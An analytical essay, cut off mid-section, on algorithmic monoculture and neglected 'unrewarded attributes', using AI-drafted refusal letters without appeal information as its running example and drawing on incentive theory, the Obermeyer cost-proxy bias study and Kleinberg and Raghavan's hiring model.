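# Algorithmic monoculture and the attributes nobody rewards

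## What algorithmic monoculture is and what an unrewarded attribute is

Algorithmic monoculture is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same parts. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that plants a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) modeled the idea formally, and computer scientists, economists and philosophers have since argued over how much harm it does. Most of that argument is about mistakes, such as every employer's software rejecting the same good applicant. A related worry, which has had less attention, is about qualities of an algorithm's work that somebody cares about but no customer pays for. When many institutions use one model, such a quality could be missing from the work of all of them at once.

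Suppose the hospitals, banks and councils of a country all use the same AI model to write letters refusing treatment, turning down loans and stopping housing benefit. They all reward letters that go out the same day and give the decision and the reasons without mistakes. None of them rewards telling the reader how to appeal, including which office to write to, by what date and with what papers. The institutions aren't hostile to appeals, but they don't count them, and the company that built the model sells to institutions and has little reason to think about the people who receive the letters. So the letters are prompt and accurate, but a patient who thinks the hospital made the wrong decision doesn't know how to challenge it.

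The model here is a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many organisations adapt to their own tasks. A deployment is one organisation's use of the model for one purpose, so a hospital that uses it to write refusals and to summarise patient records has two deployments. Kleinberg and Raghavan defined monoculture as reliance on exactly the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the definition to systems with parts in common. The wider definition fits the letters better. The hospitals' supplier may have trained the model further on medical correspondence and the banks' supplier on loan files, in which case no two institutions run quite the same software. A shared component is a model, dataset or vendor that several deployments have in common.

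The opposite of monoculture is polyculture, in which decision-makers use different algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) compare the two mostly in their pure forms, reasoning that if the most extreme monoculture is fairly benign, milder ones probably are too.

Two more terms come from the study of incentives. A principal is a party that rewards a model's developer or operator for results, for example a paying customer. An attribute is one feature of a system's work that somebody can measure or at least describe, such as its speed, accuracy or fairness to third parties. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use both words in a model where a human cares about L attributes of the world but rewards a machine for only J of them. They call the rest "unmentioned attributes". Their example is a content recommendation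 service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only revenue and engagement because diversity is hard to measure and well-being extremely hard. In the letters, L is three and J is two.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human who leaves something out of the reward also suffers for it, but in the letters the institutions set the reward and the reader, who isn't a principal, bears the loss. An unrewarded attribute is therefore one that people care about, whether or not they are principals, but that no principal pays for, measures or trains for.

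*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) traces the attributes missing from a reward to the same causes that leave gaps in ordinary contracts. The drafters may fail to foresee a circumstance that matters, or a clause may cost too much to enforce. In AI, the counterpart of the second cause is a quality that engineers cannot turn into a working reward. Either cause could explain the letters. The hospital's managers may never have thought about appeals, or they may have found that the only sign of a letter that is easy to contest is an appeal that arrives months later, and that the number of appeals also depends on how many decisions were bad.

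Outcome homogenization is the degree to which the same people get the same result from different decision-makers. Critics of monoculture care mainly about bad results, and *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) lists "algorithmic blackballing" and "systemic exclusion" alongside outcome homogenization as names for the worry. Bommasani and colleagues call it a systemic failure when a person gets a bad result from every decision-maker. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) explains why systemic failure needs its own measure. Suppose three companies are hiring from ten excellent candidates and each wrongly rejects two. Each company's error rate is 20%, whichever two it rejects. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers, but if no two companies reject the same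 person, everyone gets at least one.

Bommasani and colleagues turn this into a ratio. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share one would expect if the failures fell independently, which is the product of the separate failure rates:

H = (share of people failed by all) ÷ (failure rate 1 × failure rate 2 × … × failure rate k)

Suppose everyone in a country gets one letter each from a hospital, a bank and a council, and each institution leaves out the appeal route in 20% of its letters. If the omissions are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so 8 people in 1,000 never see an appeal route. If all three institutions leave it out for the same people, 200 in 1,000 never see one, and H, the actual rate divided by the rate expected by chance, is 200 / 8 = 25. An H of 1 means there is no more overlap than chance would give.

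### Shared error and shared neglect

An algorithm can fail a person through error or neglect, and the two call for separate treatment. An error occurs when training or customers pushed the model towards the right result and it missed, as in a letter that gives the reader 30 days to appeal when the law allows 60. Neglect occurs when nothing pushed the model towards the right result. An example is a letter that never mentions appeals, written by a model that nobody asked or trained to mention them.

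When a letter is missing a paragraph, the cause could be neglect or a lack of skill, and the letter alone doesn't show which. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which describes an early code-writing model called Codex, contains a test that helps. It counts a model as misaligned with its user if the model produces one thing where the user would prefer another, can produce the preferred thing, and can distinguish the situations that call for each. A model counts as capable if a better prompt, or further training on a small amount of data, brings out the wanted behaviour. For the letters, someone could add an instruction to include the appeal route. If good paragraphs on appeals appear, the omission was neglect. If the paragraphs contain wrong offices and invented deadlines, the model also has a problem of skill.

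To identify neglect here, the test has to be based on the reader's preference instead of the user's. The user of the letter-writing model is the hospital, which doesn't mind either way, so by the original wording the model serves its user perfectly well.

Most of the literature on monoculture concerns error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) uses the term "shared blind spot" for an input that every one of several models misclassifies. Only some of the findings about error also apply to neglect.

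Bommasani and colleagues' measure of shared failure partly applies to unrewarded attributes. They count any negative outcome as a "failure", so a letter without an appeal route qualifies, and their framework allows the decision-makers to be doing different tasks. But their ratio, H, corrects for how often each system fails, which can hide the problem when neglect is nearly complete. If all three institutions omit the appeal route from 90% of letters, and always for the same people, H is 0.9 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.2. If they omit it from every letter, H is exactly 1, the value for no excess overlap, even though no recipient has learned how to appeal. For total neglect, the share of people failed by every institution is a better measure. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a measure combining overlap with the overall failure rate may sometimes be useful, and this share combines the two.

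The argument for using diverse models applies only partly to neglected attributes. Cohen and colleagues show that if one model errs on a given person with probability q, then t models trained on independent samples all err with probability q to the power t. If q is 0.2, using three models cuts the risk that all of them err from 20% to 0.8%. If q is 1, adding models doesn't help, and Cohen and colleagues note that no procedure can then make joint failure reliably rare without additional information. Neglect can easily produce this second case, since a reader who consults ten models that never mention appeals is no better off than a reader who consults one. Even where a second model does better, the reader may gain less than a job applicant would, because an applicant rejected by one firm can apply to another, while a patient refused by a hospital cannot turn to a bank instead.

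The best-known formal result against monoculture does not apply to appeal notices as it stands, because Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model depends on noisy rankings and on firms competing for the same candidates. The best-known defence doesn't apply directly either. Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture leaves no more people jobless than polyculture does, because the number of jobs is roughly fixed. The number of appeal notices is not fixed, and a hospital that prints one leaves no fewer for a bank's customers. Hedden and Raghavan grant that settings without such a limit are different, and give the example of film awards, where nothing prevents every jury from choosing the same actor.

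### Shared component and shared incentive

Correlated neglect occurs when many deployments neglect the same attribute at once. The cause can be a shared component or a shared incentive, meaning that the deployments' principals all fail to reward that attribute.

In the letters example, the shared component would be a model trained on a large stock of business correspondence in which refusals end with a polite phrase and a signature. Every institution that builds on the model inherits that ending unless it asks for something else, and none does. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, proposes a similar mechanism for programming. Developers who use AI assistants specify the choices they care about, and those stay varied. They leave the rest to the assistant, and those choices converge on common defaults, such as 42 as the seed that makes a program's random steps repeatable.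 An attribute that no customer rewards is very likely to be among the choices left to the model.

Models built under the same incentive can leave out the same thing even if they share no components. Suppose the hospitals buy their model from one developer, the banks from another and the councils from a third, and the three models have nothing in common. Each developer still trains for speed and correctness, because its customers pay for those, and all three sets of letters still omit the appeal route. Bommasani and colleagues concede a similar point about hiring: if every company had identical needs, human managers using no algorithm would have reason to interview the same people. The three developers provide polyculture but not the "algorithmic pluralism" that Jain and colleagues defend, which requires a real plurality of paths to different outcomes and, in some cases, decisions that rest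 on different features and values.

(A similar-sounding distinction exists and is easy to confuse with this one. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, separate "primary" monoculture, the likeness that AI agents show when nothing rewards likeness, from "strategic" monoculture, the likeness they adjust when something does. Their incentives are rewards for matching or for differing from another agent. The banks and hospitals have no wish to match each other.)

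An analyst cannot tell which cause is at work by counting omissions. Judging whether agreement between systems is surprising requires a null model, a statistical model of how often independent systems would agree anyway. Two independent systems that each mention appeals in 10% of letters will do the same thing 82% of the time, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove that for any pattern of agreement, some set of hidden factors would make the systems look independent once those factors were accounted for. A shared gap in rewards is a natural candidate for such a factor. An analyst who includes it in the null model will find little monoculture in the same letters where an analyst who leaves it out will find a great deal.

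Changing one thing and observing the result is more informative. Suppose a hospital keeps its rewards the same but switches to another developer's model. If its letters now include the appeal route, the old model caused the omission. If the route is still missing, the rewards are the more likely cause, though the two models might also have learned from the same correspondence.

A shared component and a shared incentive need different remedies. If the problem is a shared component, the developer can change the default ending, and that one change reaches every hospital, bank and council that hasn't overridden it. Institutions can also buy from several suppliers. That doesn't help if the problem is a shared incentive, and a developer who improves the default has no reason to keep the improvement if it ever reduces speed slightly. Somebody has to create a reward, which could be done through a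 law that makes a refusal invalid without an appeal notice, a clause in the purchasing contract, or an auditor who counts the notices. Bommasani and colleagues warn that organisations may lack the incentive to reduce homogenization even after somebody has identified it, and that one organisation acting alone cannot always fix it.

In practice the causes may well occur together. Suppose a council cares about appeals but bought its model off the shelf and never checked whether its letters mentioned them. The developer trained the model for what most customers pay for, so this council's letters have the gap too. The gap exists because of other people's incentives, but it reached a council that would have paid to avoid it through the shared component. Much of what follows depends on how common such councils are.

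### Three views and five questions

One view, which draws on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, is that the incentives are to blame and that unrewarded attributes would decline under polyculture too. A second, which builds on Kleinberg and Raghavan and on Bommasani and colleagues, is that the sharing is to blame, because it turns what would have been scattered local failings into a general one. A third, from Hedden and Raghavan, is that sharing does much less harm than its critics suppose. None of these works discusses a case quite like the letters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a single machine, and the others write mostly about errors and hiring, so each view has to be extended somewhat to cover neglect.

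The views part on five questions:

1. How few models serve most institutions, and how alike are those models? If hundreds of unlike models wrote the letters, there would be no monoculture to blame.
2. Do shared components produce the same outcomes in practice? A hospital and a bank might adapt one model so differently that little of the common part shows in the letters.
3. Do unrewarded attributes decline across rival models? The incentive view predicts that they do, even where the developers share nothing.
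4. Does correlated neglect do more harm than the same amount of neglect scattered about? If it doesn't, it matters much less whether the sharing caused it.
5. Do people notice and repair shared neglect sooner? A gap in every letter in the country may be easy to spot and quick to fix at the source, or it may pass for normal because nobody has seen a better letter.

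## The view that incentives cause the neglect, with or without a shared model

Under the incentive view, the letters would leave out the appeal route even if every hospital, bank and council bought its software from a different company. The argument draws on a theorem about machines that optimize an incomplete reward, older work in the economics of incentives, and a well-documented episode in American health care. Applying the theory to an industry of rival developers is a reconstruction, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

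### What happens to an attribute that the reward leaves out

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a constraint limits the possible combinations of the L attributes. Every attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value, b. The machine's reward, or proxy, rises with each of the J attributes it covers. The machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint permits.

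Their Theorem 1 concerns the state in which this process settles, if it settles at all. There, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor:

s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy leaves out

To prove this, suppose the process has settled while appeal information is still above its floor. Removing a little of that information frees some of whatever the constraint limits, and the machine can use that to increase speed. The new state is possible and scores higher, because the proxy includes speed but not appeal information. This contradicts the assumption that the process had settled.

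The recommendation service in the same paper illustrates the size of the loss. Overall value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares may add up to no more than 100. Suppose also that no attribute can go below zero. The designers would do best with 5 of each, for a total of 20. A machine that optimizes only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, value rises for a while before it flattens out and drops, so designers who judged the machine by its early results would have seen no problem.

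The proof doesn't depend on how the machine learns or what data it learns from, so the theorem is relevant to rival companies, even if their proxies differ. If a second company's machine counts revenue twice as heavily as engagement, it ends with about 8.9 of revenue and 4.5 of engagement. The service is noticeably different, but diversity and well-being are again at zero. By the same reasoning, if one developer of letter-writing software favoured speed and another favoured accuracy, neither's letters would mention appeals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't draw this conclusion, and they leave combining several people's preferences to future work.

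The proof assumes that every attribute takes resources to provide. If appeal information took none, removing it would free nothing for speed, and the proof would fail. The amount of appeal information could then stay where it started, and a model that had learned from old letters with appeal paragraphs might keep writing them although nobody rewarded it. Writing such a paragraph takes few resources, but keeping it up to date probably takes more, because the right office, deadline and papers differ between institutions and change when the rules change.

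The same assumption excludes attributes that improve as a by-product of a rewarded one. If customers checked accuracy against everything the reader has a legal right to know, accurate letters would also have good appeal paragraphs. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises fully. A developer that stops once its letters are fast enough may leave some appeal information in place, and the theorem doesn't predict how much.

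Theorem 1 also assumes that the proxy never changes, but in practice people revise what they reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a human can keep gaining by revising the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, provided the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly between revisions. This would be of limited help to the readers of the letters, because the institutions do the revising.

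An attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome in Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal". A stronger theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the human's loss is unlimited, but it requires an unrewarded attribute that can fall far enough to outweigh everything else. Unless a letter misleads the reader, it can hardly do worse on appeals than to omit them, so the unlimited loss doesn't apply to letters that merely leave appeals out.

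### How pay for one task draws effort from another

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine responds only to its proxy. Developers, however, employ people, some of whom may care whether a patient can appeal. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) allow for such workers in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which opponents feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers do some of the untested teaching without extra pay, and they work out how a bonus for test scores affects it.

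Treat the developer as the worker. Let a1 be its effort on the speed and accuracy of letters, and a2 its effort on appeal information. Customers pay w for each unit of a1 and nothing for a2. The developer's own concern for readers makes each unit of a2 worth v to it. Effort gets harder the more of it there is, and g measures how much work on one task gets in the way of work on the other. The developer chooses a1 and a2 to maximise

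w·a1 + v·a2 − ½(a1² + a2²) − g·a1·a2

The symbols and the exact cost function are a simplification that makes the arithmetic easy, but the principle is Holmstrom and Milgrom's: the worker adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. That gives a1 = w − g·a2 and a2 = v − g·a1. Substituting the expression for a1 into the one for a2 gives a2 = v − g·w + g²·a2, and therefore

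a2 = (v − g·w) / (1 − g²)

for any g between 0 and 1, so long as neither effort comes out negative.

With v = 0.6 and g = 0.5, if customers pay 0.4 for speed and accuracy, a2 is 0.4 / 0.75, or about 0.53. If they pay 1, a2 drops to 0.1 / 0.75, or about 0.13, while a1 rises from 0.13 to 0.93. The developer's staff care about readers as much as before, but they do less for them because work on speed now pays better and leaves less room for anything else. At a price of 1.2, the effort on appeals reaches zero. An attribute can therefore decline because customers want something else more, even if nobody has turned against it.

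The incentive view needs g to be positive for most of the attributes that people worry about, and theory alone cannot establish that. If the tasks don't affect each other, g is zero and a2 stays at 0.6 whatever customers pay. If work on one makes the other easier, g is negative and the effect reverses. With g at −0.5, raising the price from 0.4 to 1 lifts a2 from about 1.07 to 1.47. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly argue that the case for paying teachers a test bonus is stronger if teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking. For the letters, g could have either sign. Engineers who spend the month on response times can't spend it collecting appeal deadlines, but a developer that builds a database of each institution's rules in order to state decisions correctly has already done much of the work for appeals.

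The formula also shows how the two models fit together. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the machine's objective gives no weight to what the proxy omits, which amounts to setting v at zero. Then a2 is zero whenever the price and g are both positive. If v is positive, a2 declines gradually.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found a remedy, but it doesn't suit the hospital letters. In their example, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. They assume that the contractor can shift attention freely between the tasks and that the job is worthless if the unmeasured side gets none. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the attention to punctuality, so the homeowner does best to pay a flat fee. A principal who cares about an unmeasured quality can therefore protect it by paying less for the measured ones.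 But a hospital that doesn't mind whether its letters mention appeals has no reason to accept slower letters so that they do. If this extension of the argument is right, attributes that matter only to third parties should be neglected more than those that are merely hard to measure.

### How the rewards of many customers add up

Unlike the contractor, a developer has many customers. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies several principals who independently try to influence the same agent. Its running example is a firm taxed by several levels of government. It also discusses sales agents who act for many manufacturers, which is closer to the case of a software vendor and its clients. In the model, each principal announces what it will pay for each possible outcome, and the agent looks only at the total.

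This makes the argument very simple for an attribute that no principal values. If 300 institutions each offer nothing for appeal information, a single developer serving all of them is offered nothing for it, and so is each of three developers serving 100 institutions.

The total incentive to provide an attribute can also be zero when some customers care about it. Suppose one council would pay £5,000 a year for letters that explain appeals, and ten hospitals would each pay £500 to avoid the extra appeals. If they all have to take the same product, these sums cancel and the developer gains nothing by adding the explanation. Bernheim and Whinston describe each principal, here a customer, as first undoing what the others have offered and then setting the total it would like. The sums no longer cancel if the developer can sell the council its own version, which is fairly easy with an AI model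 that takes written instructions. So opposition from other customers matters mostly for features that are expensive to vary.

An attribute that benefits every principal slightly raises a different problem, because each principal can wait for the others to pay for it. Suppose clear appeal notices would save each of 20 hospitals £5,000 a year in telephone calls from confused patients, and would cost the developer £40,000 to provide. The hospitals would together gain £100,000, so they would be willing to pay jointly, but no single hospital would pay £40,000 to save £5,000. Bernheim and Whinston derive a free-rider result of this form for an agent whose effort determines the results. Each of J principals weighs only 1/J of the gain against the full extra cost, so the agent works less than the principals would jointly want.

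That result holds only if the agent dislikes risk and drawing out more effort means tying its income more closely to uncertain results. If the agent is indifferent to risk, separate principals can do as well as united ones. A large AI company deciding on a small feature is surely closer to indifference than a salesperson living on commission. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) go further in a companion article, *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, and show that when everyone has complete information, a plausible class of equilibria always produces an efficient action. The free-rider problem may still arise in practice, because these favourable results rely on each customer making an offer that depends on what the developer does, and a hospital that pays a list price makes no such offer.

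In these models, efficiency includes only the gains of the principals and the agent, so none of the favourable results helps a reader whom no principal represents. The claim that an attribute nobody rewards gets no reward in total is therefore much firmer than the claim that customers underpay for attributes they value a little.

### Ranking patients by cost instead of need

The best-documented case that fits the incentive view predates today's foundation models. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems buy algorithms that score patients by risk. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such algorithm's inputs, objective and scores for patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later health records. The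 data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It showed little racial bias in predicting cost, with Black patients at the median score going on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The health system spent about $1,801 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions, so Black patients had to be sicker to have the same predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients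 just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until patients of both races were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital would automatically identify from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This was neglect, because the records already contained the information about need and nobody had trained the algorithm to predict it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same data and changed only the label, meaning the quantity the algorithm learns to predict. With total cost as the label, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. The share was 21.0% with avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the total-cost label but only 12.1% under the chronic-conditions label, a tradeoff that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's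 constraint would lead one to expect.

The most important finding for the incentive view is that many separate organisations had chosen the same proxy. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016) evaluated such tools for the Society of Actuaries. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, it covered the ten most widely used algorithms and judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies also built similar tools.

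Obermeyer and colleagues measured the racial gap in only one of these algorithms. The others probably have it too, because any algorithm that predicts cost accurately will reproduce a gap in spending. A defender of the sharing view could answer that the algorithms still had a common source, insurance records with the same distortion. The label experiment counts against that as a full explanation, because changing the label nearly doubled the Black share even though the records stayed the same.

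The case doesn't match the letters perfectly, though. Health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, but they used cost as a proxy for need because it was easy to measure and because saving money was part of the purpose. They valued need but failed to specify it, whereas the institutions in the letters don't value the missing quality at all.

Incentives alone don't seem to explain the manufacturer's reaction either. When Obermeyer and colleagues got in touch, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its national data and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. In a trial with a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The company took up a fix before any customer had demanded it, so it was probably unaware of the problem to begin with. Obermeyer and colleagues add that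 other developers may not act the same way.

The doctors who made the final decision didn't close the gap. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, close to the 18.3% that a random draw among patients with the same scores would give. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. In terms of the two-task model, the doctors presumably cared somewhat about need themselves, but they acted on that concern within a ranking based on cost.

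Since then the law has given buyers a reason to look. In April 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" in health programmes that receive federal money. The ban took effect on 1 May 2025, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's guide, *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the wording of early 2026, which also requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability, among other things. A federal court has voided some provisions of the wider rule, but only those that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs*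 (2026).

An advocate of the incentive view should welcome a rule that works through the customers, because it gives them a reason to want something they had not been paying for. But the rule fits the 2019 problem awkwardly, because the duty to search depends on a tool's inputs and the fault lay in the label. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would come under the duty because it used age and sex, though it left out race. A cost-predicting tool without any such inputs would still be subject to the ban, but nobody would have a duty to search for it. The cost proxy has been slow to disappear. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the case and describes these algorithms as often designed to predict future medical spending, though this is a general description, not a count of vendors.

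### What the view predicts

If incentives cause the neglect, a hospital that only changes vendors should find the appeal route still missing, because rival models omit it too. The route should appear if the hospital keeps its vendor but starts paying for appeal information or faces a penalty for leaving it out.

The two-task model's prediction about vendors is less absolute than Theorem 1's, because developers may differ in v. Suppose a second developer has a v of 0.9 while the first stays at 0.6, with g at 0.5 for both. When customers pay 1 for speed and accuracy, the second developer puts about 0.53 into appeal information and the first about 0.13, so changing vendor helps a good deal. When customers pay 1.8, both put in nothing. Vendors should therefore differ most where customers reward speed and accuracy weakly, and grow more alike as competition over those attributes intensifies. A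 shared model would also replace many developers' values of v with one developer's, which defenders of the sharing view can build on.

The obvious test is to compare rival models, as researchers have done for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user instead of telling the truth. A shared failing would support the incentive view only if the developers hadn't trained on much the same material. A lasting difference between vendors would be harder to reconcile with the view. If one vendor's letters kept explaining appeals for years, at some cost to the vendor and with no customer paying for it, incentives alone would not explain why the others' letters didn't.

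## The view that a shared model makes the neglect general

People who blame the sharing point out that vendors differ, as did the offices that wrote letters before vendors did. Institutions have always neglected work that nobody rewarded, but they used to neglect different things. Clerks at one hospital explained how to appeal and clerks at another didn't, so a patient's chance of learning how depended on the hospital. If both hospitals adopt the same model, all their patients have the same chance, and that chance may be zero. On this view, sharing can do harm even when the shared model is better at its job than the systems it replaces.

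### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan make the formal case with a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates independently or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for every firm. A firm chosen at random hires the top candidate on its list, and the other firm then hires the highest candidate on its own list who is still available.

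Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The firms can't see these values, only their own noisy rankings of the candidates. The Mallows model, a standard description of such noise, gives each ranking a weight of phi to the power of the number of pairs it has the wrong way round. Phi lies between 0 and 1, so a ranking is less likely the further it is from the true order. (Kleinberg and Raghavan use the inverse of this phi, a number above 1.) With phi at 0.5, the correct order has a weight of 1, the two rankings with one swapped pair have 0.5 each, the two with two swapped pairs have 0.25 each, and the complete reversal has 0.125. The weights add up to 2.625, so the correct order has a probability of 1 / 2.625, or 38%. A smaller phi means less noise, and at 0.46 the probability of the correct order rises to 41%.

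Let the private rankings have a phi of 0.5 and the shared one a phi of 0.46. The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. The combined expected value of their hires is then 2.472, slightly less than the 2.483 they could have expected if both had kept their own rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road lengthens every driver's journey because each driver has good reason to take it.

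The firm that hires first gains from the better ranking, and its expected hire rises from 1.429 to 1.472. But the second firm's expected hire falls from 1.054 to 1. Part of that fall occurs because a more accurate rival leaves weaker candidates behind. Even if the second firm kept its own ranking, its expected hire would drop to 1.029 for that reason.

The remaining drop, from 1.029 to 1, comes from using one ranking twice. It occurs when the shared ranking puts the middling candidate first. Such a ranking has already underrated the best candidate, and 31.5% of the time it puts the best candidate last, so the second firm hires the worst. A second firm with its own ranking would prefer the worst candidate to the best only 23.8% of the time. Although that ranking is less accurate overall, its mistakes are independent of the first firm's. Both firms miss the best candidate 12.7% of the time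 with the shared ranking and 11.6% of the time with separate rankings.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that Mallows rankings always allow this trap. However accurate the private rankings are, some better shared ranking exists that both firms will adopt to their joint loss. The argument starts with a shared ranking just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between adopting it and keeping its own. In the example this happens at a phi of about 0.468. At that point, the total talent hired by two sharing firms equals that of a first hire made with a private ranking plus that of a second hire made with a private ranking after a rival has used the shared one. If both firms had kept their own rankings, the first hire would be just as good and the second would be better, because a less accurate rival leaves better people behind. The total is therefore higher without the shared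 ranking. This is still true when the shared ranking is slightly more accurate, and both firms then strictly prefer to adopt it.

In the example that stretch is short, and the loss is under half a percent. Once phi for the shared ranking falls below about 0.45, the extra accuracy outweighs the repeated mistakes and sharing raises the total. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% for three candidates with a different kind of noise. They can also construct cases where sharing turns the total from positive to negative, if a bad hire can cost a firm more than it brings in. Under another standard model of rankings, Plackett–Luce, sharing has no effect, because the chance that a candidate comes next on a list depends only on who is left, so an early mistake doesn't make a later one more likely. The result shows that sharing can lower the quality of decisions without a crisis or breakdown,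 but not how often it does.

A hospital choosing letter software is in some ways like one of these firms. It compares its own results with and without the product, and they may well be better with it. But this comparison doesn't measure how patients fare once every other institution has made the same choice.

### Exclusion from everywhere at once

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the loss to the firms. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman discuss the loss to the people those firms turn away, and Jain and colleagues build on their argument.

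A bank's software might mark down everyone who applied on a Sunday because of an accident in the data it learned from. The rule is arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense, since it doesn't serve the bank's aim of lending to people who will repay. They argue that the bank doesn't wrong the Sunday applicants just by being arbitrary. It mustn't discriminate by race or abandon criteria it has promised to use, but it has no duty to the applicants to run its business well. The applicants can also try another bank.

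But if every bank uses the same software, the Sunday applicants can't borrow anywhere. Shutting someone out of credit altogether is a serious harm that needs a justification, and even the bank's own interests can't justify an arbitrary rule. A rule that predicts repayment has some justification, but Creel and Hellman doubt that this is always enough when the exclusion is so wide. They conclude that the uniformity should be fixed. A lender can often find several models that perform about equally well, and could pick one at random for each applicant, so that an applicant whom one model misjudges still has a chance with another.

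The argument applies fairly well to the missing appeal route. The hospital gains nothing by leaving the route out, so if every institution leaves it out, a whole population has trouble contesting decisions and no benefit offsets that harm. An institution that wanted fewer appeals would benefit, however. The remedy of picking a model at random applies less well, because it helps only if some of the models include the appeal route.

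Jain and colleagues describe the danger using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place that people must pass through to reach some range of opportunities, such as a university's admissions process. A bottleneck's severity depends on its pervasiveness, Fishkin's term for how many people and opportunities it affects, and on its strictness, which ranges from a weak preference to an absolute bar.

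The extreme case is an imaginary society, first described by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which warriors get everything worth having and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Equal training from birth would make the contest fairer, but it wouldn't help a gifted carpenter, or a child who would fight well because of strengths the contest doesn't measure. Any quality the contest doesn't measure goes unrewarded throughout the society, because there is no other contest. Jain and colleagues think a bottleneck this severe calls for intervention even if the test is accurate and its purpose legitimate.

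By these standards the letters would be a pervasive bottleneck but not a very strict one. Everyone who is refused something gets the same kind of letter, but a determined patient can still telephone the hospital, and a patient with a lawyer in the family will find the right office. The omission would most harm people who have nobody to ask.

The bottleneck argument is a weaker objection to sharing a model than it first appears. A system of algorithms can be plural in its components, its criteria, its decision-makers or the opportunities that people actually receive, and Jain and colleagues hold that only plurality of opportunities matters for its own sake. They imagine a society in which one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year, and they count it as plural in the way that matters. They would presumably have no complaint about a single model that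 explained appeals to everybody. Their argument counts against sharing only if there is reason to think that the shared model will leave out the route to appeal where some separate systems would have included it.

### One motive in place of many

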